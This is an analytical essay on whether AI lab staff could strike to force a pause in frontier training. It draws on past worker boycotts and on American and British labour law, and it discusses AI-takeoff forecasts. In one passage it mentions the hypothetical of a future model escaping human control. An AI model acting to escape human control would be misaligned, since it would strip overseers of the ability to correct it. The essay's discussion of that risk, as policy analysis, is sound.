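In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A newspaper reported that the centre would help develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, privately asked the university for assurances and received none. On 4 April Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, announced a boycott. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their letter, in which they refused to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

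KAIST replied within hours that it had no intention of developing such weapons, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Walsh told reporters that this left some questions unanswered, and he wanted to consult the other signatories before ending the boycott (Crowder, 2018). By 9 April, KAIST's president had also promised that the university would do no research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott.

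Of these refusals, the KAIST boycott is the closest in form to a conditional strike, because the researchers named one person who could meet their demand and said exactly what that person had to do. Private requests had failed for more than a month before public pressure succeeded in five days.

But the university gave up very little. It said that it had never intended to build the weapons, so it could make the promise without cancelling anything. The researchers also could not check whether it kept its word. Walsh told NDTV that it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful control of an unmanned submarine, one of the centre's first projects, when it was underwater and out of contact. The assurances Conn quotes do not address that problem. KAIST and Hanwha could also have continued their work during the boycott, because none of the signatories came from South Korea and they withheld only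 visits and collaboration. Strikers at an AI lab would put much more pressure on their employer by withholding their own work, but the lab would also lose much more than KAIST did if it agreed to pause training.

### Where lab staff fit

The geneticists and flu researchers ran their own laboratories, so they could postpone an experiment and work on something else without asking a manager or losing pay. At an AI lab, executives decide which models to train. Dario Amodei's decision to put off Anthropic's next pretraining run was much closer to what Berg and the flu researchers did than anything one of his engineers could do alone.

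Most lab staff are more like the laboratory scientists of 1986. They cannot easily refuse one kind of work and keep their jobs, and in July 2026 they too asked the government for help rather than refusing. But a lab would struggle to start a large training run without the people who know how to set one up, whereas SDI could manage without a particle theorist at Princeton. A few hundred employees with that knowledge might therefore achieve more by refusing than thousands of professors did.

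Competition from other labs would remain a problem. Joliot's team refused to delay publication partly because they expected others to publish first, and they were competing mainly for scientific credit and research funds. AI companies are competing for far more money. By contrast, the flu researchers earned no revenue from more transmissible viruses, and nobody was close to selling mirror bacteria.

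Scientists' restraint has also lasted longer when someone else could enforce it. Journal editors could refuse to print a paper on fission in 1940, and the NIH could refuse to fund unsafe experiments on DNA or bird flu. Funders are now doing the same for mirror life. Frontier labs can do without journals and research grants, but they need investors, chips and electricity, none of which their staff control. Even a successful strike would therefore probably need support from a government or a major investor to keep training from resuming after the strikers returned to work.

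## Strikes by industrial workers over what their work was for

Building labourers, engine mechanics and dockworkers, like lab staff, work on projects that other people choose. Most of their strikes are about pay and conditions, but a few groups have refused to build an office tower, overhaul an engine or unload a ship because of what it was for. Most of these groups kept earning because they refused one job and carried on with others.

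### Sydney's green bans

In the early 1970s developers were rapidly filling low-rise Sydney with office towers. The unskilled labourers, scaffolders, riggers and hoist drivers on their sites belonged to the New South Wales Builders Labourers Federation, a branch of a national union with about 11,000 members in the state. In May 1970, according to the Australian Greens' *Green Bans*, the branch's executive resolved that workers had a right to insist that their labour not be used in harmful ways. Members put this into practice through green bans, refusing to work on projects that would destroy parkland, working-class housing or historic buildings.

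The first ban protected Kelly's Bush, harbourside bushland where the developer A.V. Jennings planned to build luxury houses. Thirteen local women had failed to persuade the council and the state government to save it, so they asked the union for help. The National Museum of Australia's *First green bans* explains that the union would not act without evidence of local support and asked the women to call a public meeting. More than 600 people came, and the ban began on 17 June 1971.

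Jennings threatened to bring in non-union labour. According to Marxist Left Review's *The NSW BLF*, a detailed but partisan history, workers on another Jennings site replied that if the company felled a single tree at Kelly's Bush, the building they were working on would stay half-finished for ever. Thomas (1973) says in the union's own account, *Taming the concrete jungle*, that Jennings faced a ban on all its Sydney projects. The company could probably have found enough people to build a few houses, but it had far more to lose on its other sites. It eventually sold the land to the council.

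Members voted on bans at mass meetings. Thomas describes one in late 1972, when building jobs were scarce, where only about half a dozen people opposed a ban on demolishing an old pub. A show of hands in front of workmates is weak evidence of what people privately think. The branch election of October 1973 is better evidence. The leaders' team won it by two to one against opponents who criticised many of the bans.

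Hogg's *Green Bans Forever* counts more than forty green bans between 1971 and 1975, and another list has 54. Hogg values the development they held up at about $3 billion, while Marxist Left Review gives $5 billion. These figures are the value of the projects, which is much more than the developers lost by waiting. One scheme, for towers in the historic Rocks district, accounted for about $500 million.

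Much of the banned work needed little training, yet developers struggled to replace the labourers. One reason was that the engine drivers' union, whose members operated Sydney's bulldozers, joined many of the bans. When bulldozers arrived at The Rocks early on 24 January 1972, about 30 residents sat down in front of them, and the drivers' union then stopped the work. Strikebreakers also knew that labourers had knocked down walls built by non-union workers in earlier disputes.

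Most members lost little from the bans while the building boom lasted. Dave Shaw, a labourer quoted by Marxist Left Review, said workers could ban jobs "left, right and centre" because there was always another one down the road. A Sydney labourer could leave an office tower to build a hospital, but a researcher who left one AI lab would mostly find the same work at another.

In 1973, employers locked union members out of building sites to force the branch to drop the bans. Justice Aird of the federal arbitration commission ended the lockout within days. According to Hogg, the judge reasoned that green bans were not industrial issues, because they did not concern relations between employers and employees. Google's management now uses a similar distinction against the union campaign at DeepMind.

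### What the bans saved

Kelly's Bush is now a public reserve. The bans also helped save many of the oldest buildings in The Rocks, stop a sports stadium in Centennial Park and block a car park under the Botanic Gardens. The union's demand over the gardens was limited. It said it would do the work if the builders spared three old fig trees and protected the other plants from fumes. The government could not or would not meet those conditions, and shelved the car park in August 1972.

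Other bans achieved less. Developers demolished the Theatre Royal, though they promised to build a new theatre in its place. In Victoria Street, where a ban protected cheap housing, the developer eventually had to change the plans, but the residents had already been forced out.

The union imposed the bans for only about four years, and many of the places they protected have survived for more than fifty. Public opinion and the law changed while the buildings were still standing. The state passed a heritage law in 1977 and a new planning law in 1979, and both made it harder for developers to revive their old schemes. A pause in AI training would need similar changes before it ended, because a lab could start a postponed run as soon as the strikers lost their leverage.

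### How employers and a rival leader broke the branch

The branch's most dangerous opponent was Norm Gallagher, the national secretary of its own federation. In June 1974 the employers persuaded the courts to cancel the federation's registration, which had given it a place in Australia's system of wage arbitration. Marxist Left Review says the employers made it clear that the federation could have its registration back if Gallagher got rid of the New South Wales leaders and rolled back the bans. Gallagher had his own reasons to agree, since the branch had grown to nearly half of the national membership and its best-known leader, Jack Mundey, was a possible rival.

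Gallagher arrived in Sydney on 12 October 1974 and set up a new branch with money from employer groups, according to Reason in Revolt's *New South Wales Builders Labourers' Federation*. Within a week, a leading builder was sacking labourers who refused to join the new branch, and other builders followed. In the first three weeks, 7,000 people still signed up with the old branch and fewer than 1,000 with Gallagher's. Crane drivers struck for six weeks in support of the old branch, until Gallagher flew in replacements from Melbourne. On 24 March 1975 a mass meeting voted, on its leaders' advice, to join the new branch. Gallagher's officials soon lifted some of the bans.

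By then the building boom had ended, and a labourer who lost one job could no longer count on finding another. Other explanations vary by source. Marxist Left Review mainly blames larger unions that stood aside. In *On the Defeat of the NSW Builders' Laborers*, Taft (1975) argued within the Communist Party, to which Mundey also belonged, that the branch had treated its isolation from other unions as a virtue. Taft also said that carelessness about union rules and accounts had given Gallagher grounds to attack it. Elder (1994), writing from the employers' side in *The Australian Building Construction Employees & Builders Labourers Federation*, also concluded that the campaigns had isolated the branch. Taft and Elder had little in common politically, and Taft had raised the problem years before the defeat, so isolation was probably a real weakness. Mundey later accepted part of the criticism,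 saying that "we took on too much".

Lab staff who joined an established union would face a similar risk. A national union might back a campaign over military contracts but refuse to spend money or risk its legal position on a strike for a pause.

### Chilean engines in Scotland

In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew the elected government, and Hawker Hunter jets bombed the presidential palace. A few days later, members of the engineering union at Rolls-Royce's plant in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, passed a motion condemning the coup. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) reports that the plant was by then the only one in the world that serviced the Hunter's engines.

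Four of those engines were in the plant the following spring. *Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*, published by the machinists' union IAMAW, says that an inspector discovered where they came from by reading the paperwork. He refused to work on them, and so did his colleagues. ZNetwork's *workers can halt the war machine* says that 3,000 union members backed the refusal. The workers kept servicing other engines, so this was a partial strike that cost them little in wages. The Herald reports that it lasted four years, until the engines disappeared from the factory one night in 1978.

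The refusal's effect on Chile's air force is much harder to establish. *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (Bustos Sierra, 2015) makes the claim in its title, and the British Council's synopsis of Bustos Sierra's documentary, *Nae Pasaran*, repeats it. A Jacobin article about the film says "most" of the air force. These are hardly independent estimates, since the second and third come from descriptions of Bustos Sierra's own film. A Hunter has one engine, so holding four engines could directly ground at most four aircraft. The boycott could have grounded many more if Chile had nowhere else to send its other engines as they wore out, which is plausible if East Kilbride was the only plant that could service them. But Britain also restricted arms sales to Chile from 1974, so the boycott may not have been the only reason any jets stayed grounded.

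In 2015 Chile gave three of the men its highest honour for foreign civilians. The award recognised their solidarity with the regime's victims and gives little indication of how many aircraft they stopped. The men did not know for decades whether they had achieved anything.

The workers' refusal achieved part of what they wanted as long as the engines stayed broken, whatever Rolls-Royce or the Chilean government decided. A strike at an AI lab would also slow research while it lasted, but probably by too little to satisfy the strikers, who would still need concessions from their employer.

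### Cargo from the Soviet Union and South Africa

Dockworkers have repeatedly refused to handle goods from countries whose governments they opposed. On 9 January 1980, two weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the president of the International Longshoremen's Association ordered its members to stop handling Soviet cargo indefinitely. Dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts obeyed. Allied International, an American company that imported Soviet wood products, could no longer get its goods unloaded and sued the union. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the boycott was an unfair labour practice.

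Allied, a timber importer, could not meet the union's demand that the Soviet army leave Afghanistan, where it stayed until 1989. Mo Abu Baker's proposed strike for an international framework has a similar weakness, because AI labs could not create one on their own, although they could lobby for it.

The San Francisco boycott of 1984 was smaller. Members of Local 10 of the West Coast dockworkers' union protested apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, by leaving South African cargo in the hold of the *Nedlloyd Kimberley* while unloading the rest of the ship. Supporters demonstrated at the pier. The dockworkers unloaded the cargo after 11 days because the employers had obtained a federal court order and the union faced heavy fines.

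The delay can hardly have hurt South Africa's economy, but it gave the local campaign against apartheid a focus. Nelson Mandela thanked the dockworkers when he spoke in Oakland in 1990. Supporters of a short AI strike hope for the same kind of publicity. But the dockworkers added to a movement that already had allies in many countries, and apartheid lasted for years after the boycott.

Another refusal in 1984 had a clearer result, even though the workers had much less power to disrupt trade. On 19 July Mary Manning, a cashier at a Dunnes Stores shop in Dublin, followed her union's instructions and refused to sell a customer South African grapefruit. Managers suspended her, and about ten colleagues joined her on strike. Dunnes could easily run its shops without them, but the strike went on for nearly three years, until the Irish government banned imports of South African goods. A dozen workers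 with so little leverage can evidently influence a government if they hold out long enough, but few strikers are as patient or have as much public sympathy.

### How often ordinary strikes succeed

Strikes of this kind are too few for useful statistics, and most modern figures on ordinary strikes count stoppages and lost working days without recording who won. But the US Commissioner of Labor recorded results for 36,757 strikes between 1881 and 1905, mostly over pay, hours and union recognition. Strikers won all their demands at about 48% of the workplaces involved, won some of them at 15%, and lost at 37%. They won everything at about half of the workplaces when a union had called the strike, compared with about a third when no union had.

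The difference does not prove that unions made strikes succeed, because unions may have chosen to strike when they were likely to win, and they were often strongest in trades whose workers were hard to replace. The figures also come from a period with very different labour laws. They do not show that a strike for an AI pause would have a one-in-three chance of success, since employers in the 1880s could usually grant a pay rise and stay in business. Still, the record gives organisers at labs without unions some reason to build an organisation before calling a strike.

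### Whether lab staff have the same advantages

The industrial workers who held up the most work controlled something their employers could not get elsewhere. A Sydney developer who changed contractors would meet the same union on the new site, and Chile apparently had no other plant for its engines. The San Francisco dockworkers had less leverage, because shippers could send later cargo through other ports. A strike at a single AI lab would be more like the dockworkers' strike, because customers and investors could turn to the lab's rivals. Workers would have to strike at all the leading labs to come close to the control that Sydney's builders had over a whole city.

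The builders also had years of practice at acting together. Members had opposed a corrupt and violent leadership since the 1950s and replaced it in the 1960s. In 1970, a year before the first green ban, they won a five-week strike over pay. During general stoppages their officials went without pay too. By the time the leaders asked members to give up work to save a park, most of them had seen the union win something for them. Most frontier-lab staff have no union, and if they struck for a pause they would be starting with the hardest demand they are ever likely to make. They might do better to start with a smaller one, such as protection for colleagues who report safety problems, because it would let them learn who keeps their word before they attempt more.

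Sydney residents supported the union by organising meetings and blocking bulldozers, and their requests for bans helped it answer the charge that it was imposing its own views on the city. Even so, Hogg shows that the press remained largely hostile, and that critics called the bans authoritarian and told the union to use the ballot box. AI strikers would face the same complaint. They could adopt the union's rule and promise to strike only if an outside group, such as a citizens' assembly, asked them to. Such a group would not represent everyone affected by AI, but the 600 people at a meeting about Kelly's Bush did not represent all of Sydney either.

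The advantage that would be hardest for an AI strike to reproduce is the small size of each demand. Jennings could give up one housing scheme and go on building elsewhere, whereas proposals for an AI strike usually ask a lab to give up its most important work to end a disruption that may last only a few weeks.

Staff could narrow the gap by banning one training run at a time. They might refuse to work on a named run until an outside evaluator had examined the lab's safety plan, while continuing to serve customers and do other research. If managers tried to staff the run with other people, everyone could stop work, as the builders threatened to do on Jennings's other sites. A lab could meet that demand without giving up its business. This would delay only one run, much less than most supporters of a pause want, and staff would have to organise again before the next.

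## What the law protects and what strikers could lose

Staff at an American lab would take a legal risk if they copied Sydney's builders by refusing one job and carrying on with the rest. US law gives much stronger protection to people who stop work altogether than to people who stay and choose their tasks, and it may protect neither group if the strike is about what the company makes. British law leaves more room for partial refusals but sets tighter limits on what a strike can be about. Striking would not ordinarily be a crime in either country, so the main questions are whether a lab could dismiss strikers and what they would lose if it did.

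### Whether American law covers a strike about the product

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 limits this by giving employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the US Supreme Court protected workers who had walked out without making a specific demand. They had left because it was too cold, according to the NLRB's *The Right to Strike*.

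The Act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, reward, assign or direct other employees. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. Most research engineers would probably be protected, but many team leaders would not. Directing AI agents would not make someone a supervisor, since agents are not employees. Organisers who want famous researchers to walk out first should therefore check whether those researchers also run teams.

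It is less clear whether a demand for a pause counts as mutual aid or protection. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that opposed writing an anti-union law into the state constitution and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that it controlled neither matter. The Court protected the newsletter because employees can try to "improve their lot as employees" by appealing to legislators. But it added that some conduct might be "so purely political" that section 7 would not cover it, and left the Board to decide case by case.

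The law could easily fail to protect a strike to prevent human extinction. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board refused to protect nursing-home staff who called a state hotline about excessive heat, on the grounds that they were worried about the patients rather than their own working conditions. A lab could argue the same about researchers who stop work to protect the public.

Strikers who criticise their employer's product also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company dismiss technicians who had distributed leaflets attacking its television programmes. The technicians were in a dispute with the company, but the leaflets did not mention it. Strikers who tell the public that their lab's models might kill everyone would do well to say in the same leaflet what they want from their employer.

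What the law protects also depends on who is in office. *Don't Be Evil* (Changfong-Hagen, 2021) reports that Google dismissed five activist employees within three weeks in late 2019. Some of them had organised against the company's work for the US border agency, and the NLRB's lawyers at first said that federal labour law did not cover this. Data Center Dynamics' *Google says its employees have no legal right to protest contract decisions* reports that in May 2021, after President Biden had replaced the general counsel, the NLRB said Google had "arguably violated" the law by dismissing three of them. The statute had not changed, but Changfong-Hagen notes that the Board generally favours management under Republican administrations and employees under Democratic ones. Strikers in December 2026, under a Republican administration, should therefore expect the narrower reading.

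The courts have not settled the matter either. In 2024 the Board ruled for a Home Depot employee who had refused to remove a Black Lives Matter slogan from a uniform. A federal appeals court threw out the decision in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute* (2025). But *Eighth Circuit Upholds Businesses' Discretion to Control Their Own Brands* explains that the judges only assumed that section 7 covered the slogan, and decided the case on the company's reasons for banning it.

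Strikers would be much safer if they demanded something about their own treatment. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees walked out over conditions at their own workplace, specifically the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google then ended forced arbitration of harassment claims.

A demand for a pause can also concern working conditions. If a lab is building AI systems to do its researchers' jobs, those researchers have an ordinary interest in stopping it, and job security is a traditional subject of strikes. This is probably the best argument that section 7 covers a strike against recursive self-improvement. But the strikers' concern for their jobs would have to be sincere. If all their public statements were about extinction, the lab's lawyers would say that this concern was an afterthought.

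### Replacement and partial strikes

Even a fully protected striker can lose their position. In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* explains that such strikers remain employees and the company cannot discharge them. But if someone else has their job when they offer to return, they must wait for a suitable vacancy. According to Smith's *NLRB Limits Right to Permanently Replace Strikers* (2016), they go to the top of a rehire list but lose the right to be recalled if they find equivalent work elsewhere.

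This threat is weakest against the scarce specialists a lab would struggle to replace, and stronger against the software engineers and data staff organisers would need to make the strike large enough.

People who strike against an unfair labour practice, such as the dismissal of a colleague for lawful organising, have better protection because the employer can neither dismiss nor permanently replace them. If a lab sacked the organisers of a pause campaign that counted as protected activity, the remaining staff might therefore have a safer reason to strike than the pause itself.

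Doing only safety work, as the May 2026 draft pledge would allow, is probably the riskiest option for an American employee, even though it sounds milder than a walkout. According to OnLabor's *Making Bad Law Worse*, the National Labor Relations Board denies protection to strikers who stop work for part of the day and so escape the "risk of replacement and loss of pay". Sheppard Mullin's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal* also lists partial strikes and slowdowns as unprotected. A lab could therefore dismiss anyone who worked only on safety, or anyone it caught in a covert research strike. Staff could avoid this by first getting a manager to agree to transfer them to safety work.

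Mo Abu Baker's plan for a short strike, with the threat of more, has a related weakness. The NLRB does not protect people who follow "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again". In the Supreme Court's 1949 case, workers had stopped work 27 times in five months, which is very different from two strikes a year apart. But the Board has since widened the rule, and a public promise of repeat strikes would help a lab prove such a plan. Organisers would be wiser to call one strike and decide about another only after it had ended.

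Occupying an office is also unprotected. After the sit-ins over Project Nimbus, former Google employees filed a charge with the NLRB alleging that the company had retaliated against about 50 people for a peaceful protest (TechSpot, *Ex-Google staff claim terminations over Israeli contract protest were illegal*). Both the subject and the form of the protest would count against those who had occupied an office for eight hours.

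Strikers must also take reasonable precautions against serious, imminent damage to the employer's property. In *Glacier Northwest* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed a company to sue a union whose drivers had walked out with wet concrete in their lorries. A crew leaving a training run should probably first save the model's parameters and hand over control of any AI agents. The lab can still lose time and money, which is the purpose of a strike.

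### Whether the danger itself gives a right to stop

Under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment are not on strike. The rule may not cover people who stop work because they think it could kill them, but if it did, a no-strike clause would not bind them.

The Board and the courts require objective evidence of the danger, not just sincere fear. The NLRB's example of a qualifying walkout is one over defective ventilation in a spray-painting shop. Even exposure to radiation may not qualify, as workers found at TNS, which made ammunition from depleted uranium. They walked out over their exposure, and in one decision in the long case that followed, the NLRB's *TNS, Inc*, the Board overruled a judge who had sided with them. It found that nobody had proved the conditions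 abnormally dangerous, so the company could replace the workers. It did not decide whether an employer may permanently replace workers who do meet the test, which the two sides also argued about in the NLRB's *TNS, Inc* (1999).

An AI researcher would have a weaker case than the TNS workers. If a future model escaped human control, the researcher would be in no more danger at the office than at home, and in no more danger than people who had never worked for the lab. Section 502 might help staff who had to handle dangerous pathogens for a lab's biology research, but it gives almost no support to a strike over frontier training.

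### What the 1982 rulings would mean for a lab

In 1982 the Supreme Court decided two cases, about two months apart, on the American dockworkers' boycott of Soviet cargo. The union lost the first and won the second.

In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International, Inc* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that an importer could sue a dockworkers' union for damages over a political boycott. Congress had banned secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company to stop dealing with another. The dockworkers had no dispute with the importer, the shipping line or the firm that unloaded the ships, but their boycott harmed all three. The union argued that its members only wanted to avoid work they found morally repugnant. The Court held that the union was responsible for the foreseeable harm to neutral firms and that the law made no exception for political boycotts. It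 also rejected a free speech defence, because the boycott was "designed not to communicate but to coerce".

Staff who strike against their own lab over its training are not conducting a secondary boycott, but technicians at a separate data-centre company would be if their union called them out to stop that company from serving a lab. Organisers may want to recruit those technicians because they could disrupt a training run quickly, but the technicians' union could face a large claim for damages.

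In the second case, the US Supreme Court's *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), an employer asked a federal court to order the dockworkers back to work while an arbitrator decided whether they had broken the no-strike clause in their contract. The Court refused. A 1932 law stops federal judges from banning stoppages that grow out of a labour dispute, and the disagreement over the contract was such a dispute, even though the workers' motives were political. Congress had voted down an exception for political strikes that year.

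According to a footnote in that ruling, however, an employer may discharge or discipline people for a purely political stoppage, because section 7 does not protect them. A company may therefore be free to sack strikers even if a judge cannot order them back to work.

Most lab staff have no union contract, and the Court left open whether a political stoppage is a labour dispute when the workers have no contract. The justices suggested that it might be, because the dockworkers were refusing particular tasks that their own employer had assigned. A lab would therefore probably fail to get a federal order ending a walkout, though it might not need one.

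Mo Abu Baker's demand for an international framework would be the hardest to defend because a lab cannot grant it, though it can limit its own training runs. In *Eastex*, the Court quoted with apparent approval a scholar who thought employees should be free to speak about matters their employer cannot control, but who found it "more convincing" to deny them protection when they use economic pressure over such matters.

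### Strikes at several labs and antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a pledge covering staff at three competing companies might look like one. The strikers are probably safe. In *Apex Hosiery* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a strike that stopped a factory's shipments did not by itself break the main antitrust statute, because nobody had shown that it affected competition or prices, or that the strikers meant it to. Allied's antitrust claim against the dockworkers also failed in the lower courts. A lab might argue that a strike for a pause differs from a strike at one hosiery factory because it is meant to slow a whole industry. Even so, judges have been very reluctant to treat people who withhold only their own labour as a cartel.

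If three labs agree to limit the size of their models, they are competitors agreeing to restrict what they produce. Employees who helped arrange that agreement might also lose the antitrust exemption that normally shields unions, because it does not cover unions that join businesses in suppressing competition.

If strikers demand a commitment that takes effect once two named rivals have signed the same text, executives could therefore reply that their lawyers will not let them sign. Strikers could instead ask the labs to seek government approval for a joint limit. That would take longer, but the labs would find it much harder to refuse on legal grounds.

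### What Britain counts as a trade dispute

In Britain, anyone who calls a strike is persuading employees to break their contracts, so the employer could normally sue. A union has immunity only if it acts in connection with a trade dispute. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed subjects. These include terms and conditions of employment, dismissals, discipline, and how the employer divides work among staff, but not the safety of the company's products.

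*BBC v Hearn* (1977) shows that the wording of a demand can matter. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final by satellite to South Africa, because its members opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action the day before the match, holding that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from work on broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused.

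The right to refuse projects, which DeepMind staff are seeking, is very similar. Steinhorn reports management's argument that bargaining covers only matters such as hours and holiday pay. That fairly describes what a union gains from compulsory recognition, but workers can lawfully strike over a wider range of subjects. Even if management is right about what it must discuss, staff could still be entitled to strike for a contract term that it refuses to discuss.

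Denning's suggestion is a risky basis for a strike, however. In 1982 Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term about it. Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute the same year by replacing a looser test with "wholly or mainly". A demand that each researcher be allowed to decline frontier training would have a reasonable chance of qualifying, because the company could agree and carry on with volunteers. A demand that nobody work on such training would look like an attempt to get a pause through a contract term.

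### British ballots after the Employment Rights Act 2025

A union must ballot the members it wants to call out, and a majority of those voting must agree. Since parts of the Employment Rights Act 2025 took effect in February 2026, unions have had to give employers ten days' notice of a strike instead of 14, and a successful ballot has lasted for 12 months instead of six. The Act also repeals the rule that at least half of those entitled to vote must do so, but the repeal only takes effect on a date that ministers choose. A cautious union would aim for that turnout anyway, since a strike with less support would have little effect on a lab.

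The Act's most important change was to remove the 12-week limit on strikers' protection from dismissal. Employers could previously dismiss lawful strikers in many cases once that period ended. Strikers are now protected for as long as the strike lasts, if it is properly balloted and over a genuine trade dispute. They have no such protection if the dispute falls outside the legal definition of a trade dispute.

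Since 30 October 2026, employers who keep refusing to let unions into their workplaces can also face fines of up to £500,000. Stan reports that the union Prospect had already reached an access agreement with Meta covering about 5,000 UK staff. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Google said its own agreement would preserve "respectful, direct dialogue" with employees. Union access to a workplace does not widen the range of issues over which workers can lawfully strike.

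The 2025 Act kept the ban on secondary action, so a union could not call out DeepMind's staff to support a strike at OpenAI's London office. It could run a separate dispute and ballot at each company and schedule both strikes for the same date, but a delay at one would disrupt the timing.

British law gives more protection than American law to staff who refuse only some tasks, because a union can ballot for action short of a strike. But the employer does not have to pay them. In 1989 the Court of Appeal let a council withhold an officer's whole salary because he had refused to answer councillors' enquiries, although he had done all his other work. The council had warned that it would not accept partial work. A DeepMind researcher who did only safety work might keep the job but receive no pay.

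### Speaking out and stopping work

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but seldom those who stop work because of it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. British law protects a worker who tells the right person that someone's health or safety is in danger. In both places, a researcher could have a good claim if dismissed for the report but none if dismissed for walking out afterwards.

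One useful exception is that California also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Training a large model is legal, so this does not cover a general strike for a pause. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a lab ordered staff to continue a training run in breach of its own framework, those who refused could argue that continuing would break the law. They might well lose, but the possibility of making that argument gives staff a reason to press for precise promises in those frameworks.

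Strikers also need to be free to explain why they are striking. Steinhorn reports that Sofia Liguori found no other frontier lab with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the ban. DeepMind may be unable to enforce all of it, because British law voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure. But one employee said the point was "to basically intimidate people", and a clause can intimidate people even if it would fail in court.

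### Shares, visas and staff in China

Lab employees receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Someone who loses the job normally keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing even their vested equity. The company dropped the policy after it became public. Some share plans also suspend vesting during unpaid leave, so it would help strikers to read their agreements before they walk out.

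Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, often on H-1B visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship. Under federal rules, joining a strike does not by itself break the terms of the visa. A worker who is dismissed, however, has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the country.

Suppose a researcher on an H-1B visa earns $360,000 a year and has $1.2 million in unvested shares that will vest evenly over the next two years. A month on strike costs the researcher $30,000 in pay, and perhaps another $50,000 if vesting stops. If the lab dismisses the researcher on 8 February 2027, the researcher loses all $1.2 million, and the 60-day grace period ends on 9 April. Another employer would have to make an offer and file a visa petition by then. A rival lab might act in time but would want the same kind of work, while a university would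 seldom hire so quickly. Any application for permanent residence that the lab had begun might also have to start again.

A US citizen with the same job and the same unvested shares might also own $6 million in vested ones. Dismissal would cost this person $1.2 million too, but that is a sixth of their holdings, and they could look for work for as long as they liked. If the strike succeeded and the pause cut the share price by 20%, their vested shares would lose $1.2 million in value, as much as they would forfeit if dismissed. Wealthy staff can therefore best afford to lose their jobs in a failed strike, though they would also lose the most money if it succeeded.

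A strike fund could cover a visa holder's lost pay and legal fees but could not extend the 60 days. Before the strike, organisers could line up employers willing to sponsor dismissed strikers, which would reduce the risk of their running out of time. Organisers could also let visa holders support the campaign without stopping work, though a lab that employs many of them would then lose much less labour.

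Staff in China would have the least protection. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, and the only legal unions belong to a federation controlled by the Communist Party. Striking itself is not a crime, but the authorities have prosecuted labour organisers for disturbing public order. Publishing every signatory's name when a pledge takes effect would therefore be especially dangerous for an engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

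## Whether a pause won by a strike would reduce the danger

Strikers could win a pause without making people any safer. A pause helps only if something useful happens during it, and its effect depends heavily on which labs stop training frontier models.

### If only one lab stops

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks is the closest real case, although no strike caused it. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, used its computer model to estimate the effect. Lifland reports a median estimate that the decision delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which the team thinks is slightly too low.

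*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of AI research, so the research speeds up and produces better AI systems sooner. In the model, the supply of computing power grows by about 180% a year, regardless of how fast AI advances.

Delaying one pretraining run barely slows this loop, because researchers can go on testing better algorithms during those six weeks with the models they already have, and the run will benefit from whatever they find. The lab loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. If the new model would have made research 6% faster (an invented number), a 42-day delay would set the lab back by about two and a half days of progress.

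These forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. In ronbodkin's variant, AI systems are slow to learn which research results are valuable, and AI overtakes top human experts in February 2029 rather than June 2027. The six-week delay would probably have little effect in either version, since research would continue during it. But the estimate measures only lost time. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that work could matter more than the delay.

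Strikers who won a pause in pretraining might therefore gain very little time. Limits on research would gain more. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying delayed it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because every new AI model has to wait, and each late one holds up the next.

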